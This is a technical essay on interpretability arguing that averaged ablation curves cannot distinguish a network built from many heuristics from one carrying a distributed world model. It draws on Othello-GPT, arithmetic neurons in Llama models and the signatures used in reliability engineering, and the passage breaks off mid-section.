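# Why gradual ablation curves cannot tell a set of heuristics from a distributed world model

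## What an ablation curve measures, and the two hypotheses it is asked to separate

An artificial neural network computes its output through thousands or millions of small parts. Each part takes numbers from earlier parts, computes new ones from them (its activation) and passes these on. Training adjusts the connections between parts until the network performs its task. Nobody assigns the parts their jobs, so interpretability researchers have to work out afterwards what each one does. One of their oldest methods is ablation, in which they disable a part, run the network again and measure how far performance drops. To make an ablation curve, they remove more and more parts and plot performance against the number removed.

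Such a curve looks as if it could help resolve a long-running dispute about why a network performs well. The network may have learned many rules of thumb, or it may have built an internal description of its situation that it uses to produce its outputs.

### Components and replacement values

Most of the networks in this debate are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Each layer in turn adds to those numbers. The layer's attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and its MLP block (multilayer perceptron) applies a few thousand neurons to each token separately.

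A component is any part of the network that a researcher can remove on its own, such as a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer. The number of components, *n*, sets the horizontal axis of the curve, and it depends partly on which kind of component the researcher chooses. The five language models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) each have between 234 and 1,188 components if these are attention heads and MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 if they are single MLP neurons.

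As Oskin (2026) notes in *Through the Looking Glass*, a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so researchers "remove" a component by replacing its output with something else. Three replacements are common. If *A*(*x*) is the component's activation on input *x*, zero ablation replaces it with zero, mean ablation replaces it with the average of *A* over a set of inputs, and resample ablation replaces it with *A*(*x′*), the activation on some other input *x′*.

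All three remove the information the component carried about *x* in particular, but they disturb the rest of the network to different degrees. If a neuron's activation stays near 5 on every input, setting it to zero gives later layers a value that training did not prepare them for. Mean and resample ablation stay closer to the normal range. They also remove less information. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), they delete what varies across the chosen inputs and preserve what is constant.

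Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, split the damage from ablation into two effects. Deletion is the loss of information about the input *x*. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement itself, either because later layers treat *x* as a different input or because they receive a combination of activations that never arose in training. Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement that does the least harm. Any constant deletes all the information, so damage beyond that minimum has to be spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with sentences that the model had to complete with the right person's name. For the median component, the minimum was 11% of the damage from zero ablation, 33% of that from mean ablation and 18% of that from resampling, so most of the damage these usual methods measured there was spoofing.

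### From one removal to a curve

The vertical axis shows a measure of performance, often accuracy, which is the share of inputs on which the network's top answer is right. The network gives every possible answer a score, called a logit, and its top answer is the one with the highest score. The logit margin is a finer measure, equal to the correct answer's logit minus that of a competing answer, normally the strongest competitor. If the correct answer scores 12 and the strongest competitor scores 9, the margin is 3. An ablation that cuts the margin to 1 leaves accuracy unchanged, but one that cuts it to −1 makes the answer wrong. Researchers also use cross-entropy loss, which falls as the network gives the correct answer a higher probability.

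The procedure is short. Put the *n* components in an order, often a random one. Remove the first tenth and measure performance on a large set of inputs. Remove the next tenth as well, measure again, and go on until nothing is left. Then repeat with other orders and average the results. Let *S* be the set of components still intact at some step, *k* their number, and *a*(*S*, *x*) the performance on input *x* when only *S* is intact. The height of the curve is

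*C*(*k*) = the average of *a*(*S*, *x*) over the sampled sets *S* of size *k* and over the inputs *x*.

If a researcher removes components in random order, every set of *k* components is equally likely to be the first *k* removed. Removing them by estimated importance, least important first, gives a different curve for the same network, usually one that stays flat for longer.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, applied this procedure to two language models, Meta's OPT with 1.3 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion. The components they removed were attention neurons, the individual numbers that a head computes for each token as a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to. They removed a random 10% at a time until none remained, using three different random selections. At each stage, they measured how often the model's top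 guess for the next token was right on 100,000 tokens of text.

Pochinkov and colleagues also repeated the exercise with different replacement values. Besides zero and the mean, they tried "peak" ablation, which sets each neuron to its most frequent value, and three kinds of resampling, which used activations from random characters, random tokens and text generated by OPT. None of these sources is ordinary text from the test set, so this resampling is probably harsher than the standard kind. Their results at two points on the curves were as follows.

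| Replacement value | Mistral accuracy, 50% removed | Mistral accuracy, 90% removed | OPT accuracy, 90% removed | OPT loss, 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model, for comparison | 60.1% | 60.1% | 55.1% | 2.24 |
| Peak | 51.3% | 11.7% | 12.8% | 2.93 |
| Mean | 49.7% | 10.8% | 12.6% | 3.09 |
| Zero | 48.0% | 9.5% | 11.1% | 3.19 |
| Resampled, random characters | 27.0% | 1.0% | 6.2% | 4.53 |
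| Resampled, random tokens | 26.1% | 7.4% | 7.4% | 4.89 |
| Resampled, generated text | 17.9% | 4.1% | 5.6% | 4.26 |

The curves differ in shape as well as height. If Mistral's accuracy fell in a straight line from its intact 60% to zero, it would be 30% with half the neurons ablated. Under mean ablation, accuracy is still about 50% at that point and most of the loss comes later, so the curve bulges above the line. Under resampling from generated text, accuracy has already fallen to 18%, so the curve sags below it. The model and test text are the same in both cases, so the choice of ablation method alone can make the network look robust or fragile.

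The ablation methods also have no fixed ranking that could be corrected for. In a vision model that Pochinkov and colleagues also tested, zero, mean and peak ablation gave statistically indistinguishable results. In RoBERTa, an older text model, resampling from random tokens gave the lowest loss once 90% of the neurons were ablated.

The far end of the curve, where few components survive, seems especially sensitive to the choice of replacement value. Oskin picked out the components that carried a given prediction in a model of GPT-2 small's design. Removing them changed the prediction in 74% to 81% of cases, depending on the replacement value. Keeping only them and replacing everything else preserved the prediction in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. Oskin's explanation is that much of what the other components write pushes against the predicted token,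 and zeroing removes this opposition along with the rest of their output. A curve that removes components in random order may behave differently, but its last few points also measure what happens when only a few components are kept. Li and Subramani take sensible precautions. They run zero ablation, check that their conclusions hold under mean ablation, and compare each removal with the removal of a random set of the same size.

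### A heuristic ensemble and a distributed world model

A heuristic ensemble is a collection of many simple rules, each valid for some inputs or only weakly reliable, whose outputs the network adds up. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes one in detail. It examines how four language models, chiefly Meta's Llama3-8B, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =", and identifies single neurons that respond to numerical patterns. One fires on subtraction prompts whose answer lies between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Several neurons with different patterns fire on 226 − 68, each raises the logit of 158 a little, and their sum gives 158 the highest logit. For each arithmetic operation, the paper matches 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons to a rule of this kind. In such an ensemble, the logit margin on input *x* is roughly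 the sum of separate contributions *w*ᵢ(*x*) from the components *i* in *S*, and none depends on the others.

For the rival hypothesis, *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) defines a world model. The definition splits the network at some layer, so that the first part turns the input into activations and the second part turns the activations into the output. The activations contain a world model if a simple function of them, such as a weighted sum, yields a simplified description of the situation that produced the input. To exclude trivial cases, the description also has to be learned, meaning that no equally simple function gets it from the raw input, and emergent, meaning that no such function gets it from the output. It should also be causal, meaning that the output, or some aspect of it, depends on the description. A *distributed*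 world model is one that many components jointly carry for later computation to use.

The board game Othello illustrates both ideas. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers and about 25 million parameters. It was trained on 20 million games of random legal play to predict the next move from the list of moves so far (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, *From States to Dynamics*, 2026). It was not given the board or the rules. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that it predicts a legal move in 99.94% of positions.

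If Othello-GPT were a set of heuristics, it would predict the next move with rules applied directly to the list of moves so far. One such rule could be that corners are never legal in the first few moves and become likelier later. If it had a distributed world model, it would work out what is on each of the 64 squares, store the result across many neurons, and use it to determine the legal moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) summarises work in which weighted sums of the model's activations give the content of each square (empty, the moving player's disc or the opponent's) with over 99% accuracy from the end of the fourth layer on, and editing this internal board changes the predicted moves. The list of moves already shows which squares have discs on them, but the colours are harder to determine because any later move can flip them.

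### The tempting inference

If the ablation curve of such a network slopes down gradually, a natural inference is that the network is a collection of rules. On this reasoning, if performance comes from many separate rules, removing one affects only the cases that depended on it, so accuracy falls gradually as more are removed. If performance instead comes from one model of the board, every prediction depends on that model. Breaking it would give every later step a wrong board, so accuracy should hold up for a while and then collapse across all cases at once.

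The weak step is the assumption that a single world model would collapse under ablation. "One model" can mean a single description, or a single mechanism that holds the description and needs every one of its parts. Only the second meaning implies a collapse. For example, the average of a thousand thermometer readings is one temperature estimate, and losing a hundred thermometers makes it slightly noisier.

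In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which the two meanings differ. They trained small networks on modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock. The networks that learned to generalise all used the same method, representing each number as angles and adding the angles. Li and colleagues think a simple internal model may completely determine the output of networks of this kind. Sager and colleagues then changed the training rule while holding the data and starting weights fixed. By a measure of how evenly the neurons share the layer's outgoing weights, ordinary training used about 154 of 256 neurons and the modified rule about 254. The modified rule lowered test accuracy by about two percentage points, but the resulting network tolerated random deletion of neurons better. The change in training therefore altered the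 ablation curve without altering the algorithm.

### What is represented and how it is computed

The two hypotheses are also poorly opposed because "distributed world model" describes what the network represents, while "heuristic ensemble" mostly describes how it computes. Good performance doesn't establish either one. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences, and it would seem odd to credit the table with a model of the game.

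A network can also use many local rules to compute one board description, as Othello-GPT appears to do. Singh and colleagues describe a network that updates an internal board and then derives the legal moves from it, with rule-following neurons involved in both steps. The architecture favours this arrangement because an Othello game lasts up to 60 moves and the network has eight layers, so it cannot replay the game at one move per layer and must do much of the work in parallel. A parallel computation examined neuron by neuron looks like a set of small, unrelated checks, even when an overall procedure governs it. Li and colleagues think that many networks, including Othello-GPT, may combine a world model with assorted heuristics.

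An experiment might still answer the narrower question of whether the rules' outputs go straight to the logits of the next move or first combine into a representation of the board that the predictions depend on. Either way, many of the components that a researcher removes are rules. Disabling a random tenth of them makes the sum slightly less reliable if the outputs go straight to the logits, and makes the board slightly less accurate if they combine first. The vertical axis shows only how many predictions went wrong, which doesn't distinguish the two cases.

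## What averaging removes from the data

An ablation curve is the result of averaging twice. The full record of an experiment would be a table of *a*(*S*, *x*) for every set of intact components *S* and every input *x*. Averaging over the inputs gives one score for each set, *v*(*S*), but loses which inputs failed. Averaging those scores over all sets of size *k* gives *V*(*k*), the height of the curve, but loses which components mattered. *V*(*k*) is the same as *C*(*k*) from the previous section if the researcher tries every set instead of a sample.

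### From 2ⁿ scores to *n* + 1 heights

A network with *n* components has 2ⁿ possible sets *S*, because each component is either in or out. Its curve has only *n* + 1 heights, one for each *k* from 0 to *n*. With four components, 16 scores become five heights. Averaging loses nothing at the two ends, where there is only one possible set, but it replaces the six scores in the middle with their mean. With 234 components, the smallest number in Li and Subramani's comparison, about 3 × 10⁷⁰ scores become 235 heights.

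Many different tables of scores therefore produce the same curve. If one set's score rises by five points and another same-sized set's score falls by five, the curve doesn't change. Fixing the whole curve still leaves 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 scores free to vary, which is 11 when *n* is 4.

Sampling the sets in another way doesn't recover the lost numbers. Instead of removing a fixed number of components, a researcher could keep each one with probability *t*, as if tossing a weighted coin for it. The mathematics for this case comes from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can earn together. There *v*(*S*) is the payoff to a coalition *S*. Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, extended *v* from coalitions to probabilities. If player *i* joins with probability *x*ᵢ, independently of the others, Owen's function *f* gives the expected payoff. When every player has the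 same probability *t*, *f* is the sum, over *k* from 0 to *n*, of

(number of sets of size *k*) × *t*ᵏ × (1 − *t*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × *V*(*k*).

The coin-tossing researcher's average depends on the individual scores only through the heights of the ablation curve, so it gives a smoothed form of that curve. Marichal and Mathonet (2012), in *Computing system signatures through reliability functions*, proved that the two curves contain exactly the same information for systems that either work or fail.

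Information about a single component appears only when its probability changes and the others stay fixed. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a formula in which the rate at which *f* changes with *x*ᵢ alone is the average gain from adding component *i* when each other component is present with probability *t*. Averaging that gain over all *t* from 0 to 1 gives the component's Shapley value, which is its average contribution over every order in which the components could be added. The ablation curve pools the gains of all components. Its step from *V*(*k*) to *V*(*k* + 1) is the average gain from adding a random missing component to a random set of size *k*, so the curve doesn't show which components supplied the gain.

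Counting the tables that share a curve doesn't prove much on its own, because every average loses information and most of those tables probably correspond to no network anyone would propose. The argument also needs a plausible heuristic ensemble and a plausible distributed world model that produce the same curve.

### Two networks with the same sixteen scores

Network A has four components, each a heuristic that solves a different quarter of the inputs. If a heuristic is missing, the network gets that quarter wrong.

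Network B also has four components, but they are neurons that jointly carry one internal state, such as the colour of a square on an Othello board. Each neuron supplies a quarter of the signal, so with *k* neurons intact the signal has strength *k*/4. Later layers give the right answer if this signal outweighs the evidence for a competing answer, and that evidence is stronger on some inputs than others. One quarter of the inputs needs a signal of at least 1/4, another needs at least 1/2, another at least 3/4, and the last needs the full signal of 1.

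With *k* components intact, networks A and B each solve *k* of the four quarters, so their curves are the same straight line. Their scores also match for each of the 16 sets of intact components, so measuring every combination would not distinguish the networks. Neither would anything calculated from the scores, such as the damage from each single ablation, the extra damage from removing two components together, or the Shapley values, which are 1/4 for every component in both networks.

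The networks differ in which inputs fail. Some of the 16 cases are as follows.

| Components removed | Quarters network A solves | Quarters network B solves | Score of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 100% |
| 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 75% |
| 2 | 1, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 75% |
| 1 and 2 | 3, 4 | 1, 2 | 50% |
| 3 and 4 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 50% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 4 | 1 | 25% |
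| All | None | None | 0% |

Network A's failures depend on which component is missing, while network B's depend only on how many are missing, and B always fails on the hardest inputs first. A researcher who tried only one order of removal could miss this difference. If the components were removed in the order 4, 3, 2, 1, the two networks would fail on the same inputs at every step.

Averaging over inputs makes the two networks look the same. The difference remains if the researcher averages only over removal orders and keeps the inputs separate. In network A, accuracy on each quarter of the inputs falls along the same straight line, because a random removal is equally likely to hit any of the four heuristics. In network B, accuracy on the fourth quarter drops from 100% to zero at the first removal, while accuracy on the first quarter stays at 100% until the last neuron is removed.

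The record of failures isn't a general test for a world model, however. Suppose that four unreliable rules of thumb each add an equal vote for the right answer on every input, and that a quarter of the inputs need one vote, a quarter need two, a quarter need three and a quarter need all four. A network built from these rules would fail exactly as network B does, but it would have no internal description of anything. The record separates specialised components from components that contribute to a common total, and redundant rules can also contribute to a common total. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in other interpretability criteria when they looked for conflicting explanations of the same small networks.

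### Where the smooth slope comes from

The model's answer to a single input is either right or wrong. As a researcher removes components in a particular order, that answer may change several times, but in the simplest case it changes once, from right to wrong, and the accuracy curve for that input is a single sharp drop. Averaging over many inputs whose drops come at different steps produces a smooth slope, and the height of the curve at each step is the share of inputs the model still answers correctly.

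Suppose that network B had a thousand neurons instead of four, and that each input needed some fraction of the full signal. *V*(*k*) would be the share of inputs that need no more than *k*/1000. If the inputs' needs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the curve would be a straight line. If they clustered around 0.3, accuracy would hold up until about 70% of the neurons had gone and then fall steeply. A single shared state can therefore produce any declining curve, depending on how difficult the test inputs are. The sudden collapse that people expect from a world model would occur only if the inputs were nearly equal in difficulty.

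Pochinkov and colleagues' measurements leave the same ambiguity in a real model. Mistral's accuracy was about 50% with half of its attention neurons ablated. The model could have gotten the same half of the tokens right whichever neurons were missing, as in network B, or it could have gotten every token right under about half of the random selections of ablated neurons, which is closer to network A. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, but the curve doesn't show where.

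Psychologists met this problem decades ago with learning curves, which plot a group's average performance against practice. If people discover a rule suddenly but at different times, the group's average rises gradually, because each point mixes those who have the rule with those who don't. According to *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, the psychologist William Estes warned early on that an infinite variety of individual curves could produce the same mean curve, and that averaged data generally can't show how individuals learn. *Slow or sudden* traces the objection to grouping as far back as the 1930s, when Krechevsky argued that valid information about behaviour comes only from studying each individual.

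*Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves* (Donner and Hardy, 2015) tested this on 25,280 individual curves from four cognitive tasks, each curve with 500 measurements. Averaged learning curves follow a smooth power law, in which gains shrink steadily with practice. The individual curves were fitted significantly better by several power laws joined end to end, even after a correction for the extra complexity. Performance typically dipped at a join and then rose above its earlier level. Averaging had therefore hidden real shifts, though the individual curves weren't single abrupt jumps either.

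Accuracy on a single input falls in one step, but the logit margin can fall gradually. In network B, removing each neuron shrinks the margin on every input by the same amount. In network A, the margin on an input stays constant until the one heuristic that handles it is removed, then drops all at once. A plot of average accuracy also hides this difference.

### Critical components in random orders

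Networks A and B have identical tables of 16 scores, so averaging over sets removes nothing that would distinguish them, but it removes a great deal for other networks. Suppose that only component 1 of network C's four components affects its score. The score is 100% for every set that contains component 1 and zero for every other set. A fraction *k*/4 of the sets with *k* components contain component 1, so *V*(*k*) is *k*/4, the same straight line as before.

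No single run on network C follows that line. In each random order, accuracy stays perfect until component 1 is removed, then drops to zero. The average is straight only because the point at which component 1 is removed varies between runs. A researcher who kept the separate runs would see a difference from networks A and B that a published curve of the mean leaves out. With two components removed, half the runs on C score 100% and half score zero, while every run on A and B scores exactly 50%.

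Reliability engineers, who study machines whose parts wear out, worked out how much this kind of average can conceal. Kochar, Mukerjee and Samaniego (1999), in *The “Signature” of a Coherent System and Its Application to Comparisons*, describe a machine by its signature, which lists the probabilities that the first failure breaks it, that the second does, and so on, over all orders in which the parts can fail. For a network and a single input that it gets right or wrong, these numbers are the drops in the ablation curve at each step. Kochar and colleagues give two different four-part machines with the same signature:

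- One machine breaks when parts 1 and 2 have both failed, or parts 2 and 4, or parts 3 and 4.
- The other breaks when part 1 has failed along with any other part, or when parts 2, 3 and 4 have all failed.

Both machines survive any single failure and half of the possible double failures, and both break by the third failure. In the machine built around part 1, the outcome of every double failure depends only on whether that part has failed. Part 1 has a Shapley value of 1/2, and the other parts have 1/6 each. In the other machine, parts 2 and 4 have 1/3 each, and parts 1 and 3 have 1/6 each.

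Marichal and Mathonet found a more extreme pair of machines, each with six parts. All six parts matter in one machine, while the sixth part does nothing in the other, yet the averages are identical. Both machines work in every case with one part removed, in 60% of cases with two removed, in 25% with three and in about 7% with four. A curve therefore can't show how many components take part in the task, which is one of the things a researcher considering the heuristic hypothesis would most like to know.

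These results assume that adding a working part never makes the machine fail. Neural networks violate this assumption, as Oskin found with the components that push against the predicted token. Without it, an even wider range of networks can share a curve.

A small critical set in a large network can be almost invisible in an average over random ablations. Suppose that the network works as long as any one of three components remains, and that nothing else matters. Randomly removing a fraction *q* of all components takes out all three with a probability of about *q*³, which is 0.1% at 10% removed, 12.5% at 50% and about 73% at 90%. Expected accuracy is 1 − *q*³, a smooth curve that stays high for a long time and then bends down. Mistral's curve under mean ablation is fairly similar, with 83% of the intact accuracy left when half the neurons were ablated and 18% left when 90% were. Mistral doesn't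 work this way, since its average over only three random selections would then have fallen in steps of a third. But we couldn't tell that from the expected curve alone.

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for such sets in 21 language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They added noise to the input, ranked neurons by how much their activations changed, and set them to zero one by one, starting with those that changed most. They stopped when perplexity had risen at least tenfold. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a model that guessed among ten equally likely tokens each time would have a perplexity of 10. The tenfold rise took 3 to 45 neurons, depending on the model.

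| Model | Neurons set to zero | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.41 | 3.86 × 10⁶ |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.23 | 2.24 × 10⁴ |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

The paper's abstract attributes a rise in perplexity of up to 20 orders of magnitude to a model with 72 billion parameters, but the detailed results give that figure for Gemma-7B. The 72-billion-parameter model's perplexity rose about 2,000-fold. This smaller rise still ruined the model, which scored zero on seven other benchmarks, as did the two other models of about 70 billion parameters that Qin and colleagues tested.

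Removing many more neurons at random did much less damage. When Qin and colleagues set up to 1,000 random neurons to zero in the same three large models, perplexity averaged over ten trials rose only gradually, because a random set that size almost never includes all three critical neurons. By their count, the 72-billion-parameter model has more than 1.1 billion neurons, so the chance of including all three is less than one in 10¹⁸. Even if the model had only a million neurons, the chance would be about one in a billion.

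Ranking the neurons by importance isn't a reliable fix. Perplexity again rose only modestly when Qin and colleagues removed up to 1,000 neurons in order of activation size, or of how strongly perplexity responded to small changes in them. Measuring neurons one at a time would probably also miss the critical ones, because each matters little while the others are intact. Qin and colleagues measured every combination of the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, giving a complete table of *v*(*S*) for that group. Perplexity was 17.9 with all four intact, at most 18.5 with any one removed, at most 24.9 with any three removed, and about 1.6 million with all four removed.

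The spread between random trials can reveal rare damage that the mean conceals. In the same model, Qin and colleagues also set 1,000 random neurons to zero in an earlier step of the MLP blocks, the step that expands each token's numbers before the neurons act on them. Over 100 trials, the mean perplexity was 113 and the standard deviation was 191. Perplexity can't fall below 1, so a standard deviation that large means that some trials were far worse than the mean and most were better. Accuracy would show the bad trials less clearly because it can't fall below zero, while perplexity has no upper limit.

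Much of the damage in this study may come from the replacement value rather than from lost information. Qin and colleagues set neurons to zero throughout, but they also tried multiplying the critical neurons' activations by other factors. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, halving the activations raised perplexity only from 5.5 to 6.1, reversing their sign raised it to 26, and setting them to zero raised it to 3.9 million. A reversed activation is further from the correct value than zero is, so the size of the error can't explain the collapse. Zeros in these positions seem to disrupt the later layers especially badly. Qin and colleagues also found the same neurons for every text of more than ten tokens that they tried, including texts in five languages. This suggests that the neurons serve some general function that a network would need whether it relied on heuristics or on a world model.

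## How independent heuristics lose accuracy when components are removed

Network A in the previous section was an extreme case, because each input depended on exactly one rule. In the heuristic ensembles that researchers describe in real networks, several rules affect the answer on every input, and none is reliable alone. A short calculation gives the ablation curve of such an ensemble.

### The square-root law

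Suppose that a network chooses between two answers and has *n* heuristics. Each heuristic adds a number, its vote, to the logit margin. The average vote is μ, in favour of the right answer, but votes vary from input to input with a standard deviation of σ, and the errors of different heuristics are independent. With *k* heuristics intact, the average margin is *k*μ. Independent errors partly cancel, so their combined standard deviation grows more slowly, as σ√*k*. The network is right whenever the margin is above zero. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this happens with probability

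accuracy = Φ(*k*μ / (σ√*k*)) = Φ((μ/σ)√*k*),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. If the errors have some other distribution, the formula still holds approximately when *k* is large.

The table below starts from 100 heuristics with μ/σ = 0.5, each of which is right about 69% of the time on its own. The third column shows the resulting accuracy when their errors are independent, and the last column shows it when every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.1.

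| Heuristics intact (*k*) | (μ/σ)√*k* | Accuracy, independent errors | Accuracy, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | about 100% | 93.5% |
| 25 | 2.5 | 99.4% | 91.2% |
| 16 | 2.0 | 97.7% | 89.7% |
| 9 | 1.5 | 93.3% | 86.8% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 84.1% | 81.0% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 69.1% | 69.1% |

With independent errors, removing the first 75 heuristics lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point, and removing the next 24 lowers it by 30. This ensemble contains only heuristics, yet its accuracy stays nearly flat and then collapses, the pattern one might expect from a world model. The average margin, *k*μ, falls in a straight line from the first removal, even while accuracy hardly changes.

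Accuracy falls more gradually when the heuristics are weaker or more specialised. If μ/σ is 0.1, accuracy is 84% with all 100 heuristics, 76% with 50 and 69% with 25. If μ/σ stays at 0.5 but each heuristic applies to a random quarter of the inputs and adds nothing on the rest, accuracy is about 99% with all 100, 88% with 25 and 83% with 16. Even if the ensemble hypothesis is true, a researcher therefore can't predict the curve without knowing the strength and scope of the heuristics.

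Correlated errors flatten the curve further. They don't cancel, so extra votes soon stop helping, and in the example accuracy could never exceed about 94% no matter how many heuristics the network had. Heuristics that one network learned from the same data probably share some errors.

The formula doesn't depend on what the votes are about, so it applies equally to a hundred unrelated rules and to a hundred noisy readings of one internal quantity, like the thermometers in the first section. With independent rules, however, the inputs that fail would depend on which rules remain. Two sets of 16 heuristics with no member in common make independent errors, so an input that fails with one set has only a 2.3% chance of failing with the other, whereas in network B the same hard inputs fail every time.

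### Arithmetic in Llama3-8B

The arithmetic heuristics described in the first section come close to this model. Nikankin and colleagues argued for these heuristics using the behaviour of individual neurons and which prompts failed after particular components were removed, not the shape of an ablation curve.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* first measured how much each neuron affects the model's answers. It resample-ablated one neuron at a time, replacing its activation with the one from another arithmetic prompt, and measured how the probabilities of the two prompts' answers changed. In each of 16 middle and late layers, it kept the 200 neurons with the largest average effect, about 1.5% of the layer. These neurons were enough to preserve most of the model's performance when the other neurons in those layers were mean-ablated. The paper did this separately for each arithmetic operation, because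 roughly 45% of the important neurons for any one operation were unique to it.

Next they sorted the neurons into types. For each neuron, they recorded its activation on every pair of numbers from 0 to 300 whose result the model can write as one token. They then took a candidate rule, such as "the first number is even", listed all the prompts that satisfy it, and compared them with the same number of prompts on which the neuron was most active. A neuron counted as implementing the rule if the two lists shared at least 60% of their prompts. For rules about the result, they multiplied each activation by how much the neuron's output raises the logit of the correct answer, so that a neuron had to respond to the right prompts and also promote the right numbers.

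The candidate rules covered ranges, remainders, digit patterns, equal operands and, for division, small sets of results. The remainder rules alone used 11 divisors, which gave 83 rules for each operand and 83 for the result. A neuron could match several rules, and Nikankin and colleagues chose the 60% threshold by estimating by hand how many wrong matches and misses it would cause. Their count of 91% of neurons matching a rule is therefore fairly generous.

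Nikankin and colleagues ran two ablation experiments to test whether the sorted neurons do what their labels imply. In the first, they set every neuron of one type to zero and measured accuracy on 100 prompts that satisfied the rule and 100 that didn't. Accuracy on the prompts that satisfied it fell by an average of 29 points from 95%. For most types, it fell less on the other prompts. They give two reasons why the drop wasn't larger. Some neurons fail to fire on prompts that their rule covers. Every prompt also draws on rules of other types, which still support the right answer, as the vote model predicts.

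In the second experiment, the researchers took each prompt that the model got right, worked out which rules applied to the prompt's numbers and answer, and zeroed the neurons that best matched those rules. As a control, they zeroed the same number of neurons chosen at random from rules that didn't apply. The targeted removal reduced accuracy far more. They repeated the experiment on saved copies of another model, Pythia-6.9B, from different stages of its training. At every stage, zeroing 25 targeted neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

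The control is weak, however. A neuron that belongs to a rule that doesn't apply is likely to be nearly inactive on the prompt, so setting it to zero changes little. Almost any theory in which different neurons respond to different numbers predicts the same gap, including one in which the neurons jointly carry a single representation of the sum. The result is better evidence that the neurons were sorted correctly than that they work independently.

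Nikankin and colleagues also examined 50 prompts that the model got right and 50 that it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong had more matching heuristic neurons on average, so a shortage of heuristics didn't explain the errors. The neurons' total contribution to the correct logit was slightly lower on those prompts. This fits a sum of votes, but it contradicts the square-root law's simplifying assumption that every vote is equally strong.

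Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether the same neurons handle a calculation when it appears as symbols, a word problem or Python code. In three Llama models, they ranked the neurons separately for each format and kept those that ranked highly in all three formats. Mean-ablating these shared neurons quickly degraded performance, while ablating an equal number of random neurons had little effect. Averaging over random removals would have hidden most of this damage.

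They then took problems that the 8-billion-parameter model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80–85% of the failed multiplications. Copying random neurons instead corrected almost none.

The repair shows that the shared neurons carry enough information to fix the answer. It is weaker evidence of how they compute it, because the copied activations come from a run that had already reached the right result. The neurons' labels were also less stable across formats than the neurons themselves. On average, only 31% of the shared neurons fell into exactly the same heuristic families in all three formats, although the families overlapped substantially. If a neuron implements one fixed rule, its label shouldn't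 depend on whether the sum is written in words or symbols. The difference may come from noisy classification, but it weakens the case that each neuron implements a self-contained rule.

### Rule neurons in Othello-GPT

A 2024 project, which Singh and colleagues later extended, found similar neurons in Othello-GPT. Some of them help build the network's internal representation of the board. One neuron in an early layer responds when a player has just moved to A4 and B4 and C4 are occupied, and it pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "opponent's disc". This is often right, but the neuron also fires when one of the discs on B4 and C4 belongs to the moving player. The network then represents that square wrongly for a few layers until other components correct it.

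Other neurons respond to patterns of discs that make a move legal. Othello has 1,036 such patterns. The project found 610 neurons that each detect a group of patterns for one particular move with an F1 score above 0.99, where 1 means the detector never fires wrongly and never misses a case. In layers 4 to 6, neurons above this threshold covered 75% of all patterns, and lowering the threshold to 0.9 raised the coverage to 91%.

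Ablating a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average and changed that of other squares by 0.03%. The effect was specific but small, as one would expect if several neurons supported each move. In the last layer, ablating pattern neurons raised the probability of the move by 15% on average, because those neurons suppress moves. Removing a component can improve an ensemble that contains negative votes like these. The square-root law doesn't allow for this because it assumes that every vote helps. The project members' best guess was that Othello-GPT learned a collection of independent heuristics, though they couldn't rule out a single concise algorithm alongside them.

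Singh and colleagues automated the search with decision trees, which predict a quantity through a series of yes-or-no questions. For each neuron, they trained a tree to predict the activation from the contents of the 64 squares, the last move and the discs it flipped. Trees with at most four questions in a row explained more than 70% of the variance in 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. They then replaced the activations of rule-following neurons in whole layers with the trees' predictions, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the same neurons or setting them to their average activations sharply reduced accuracy, especially in layers 5 and 6.

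To test individual rules, they chose two patterns for each of the 60 playable squares, either of which would make a move there legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row. They zeroed the neurons that their trees linked to the first pattern, then compared positions with only the first pattern to positions with only the second.

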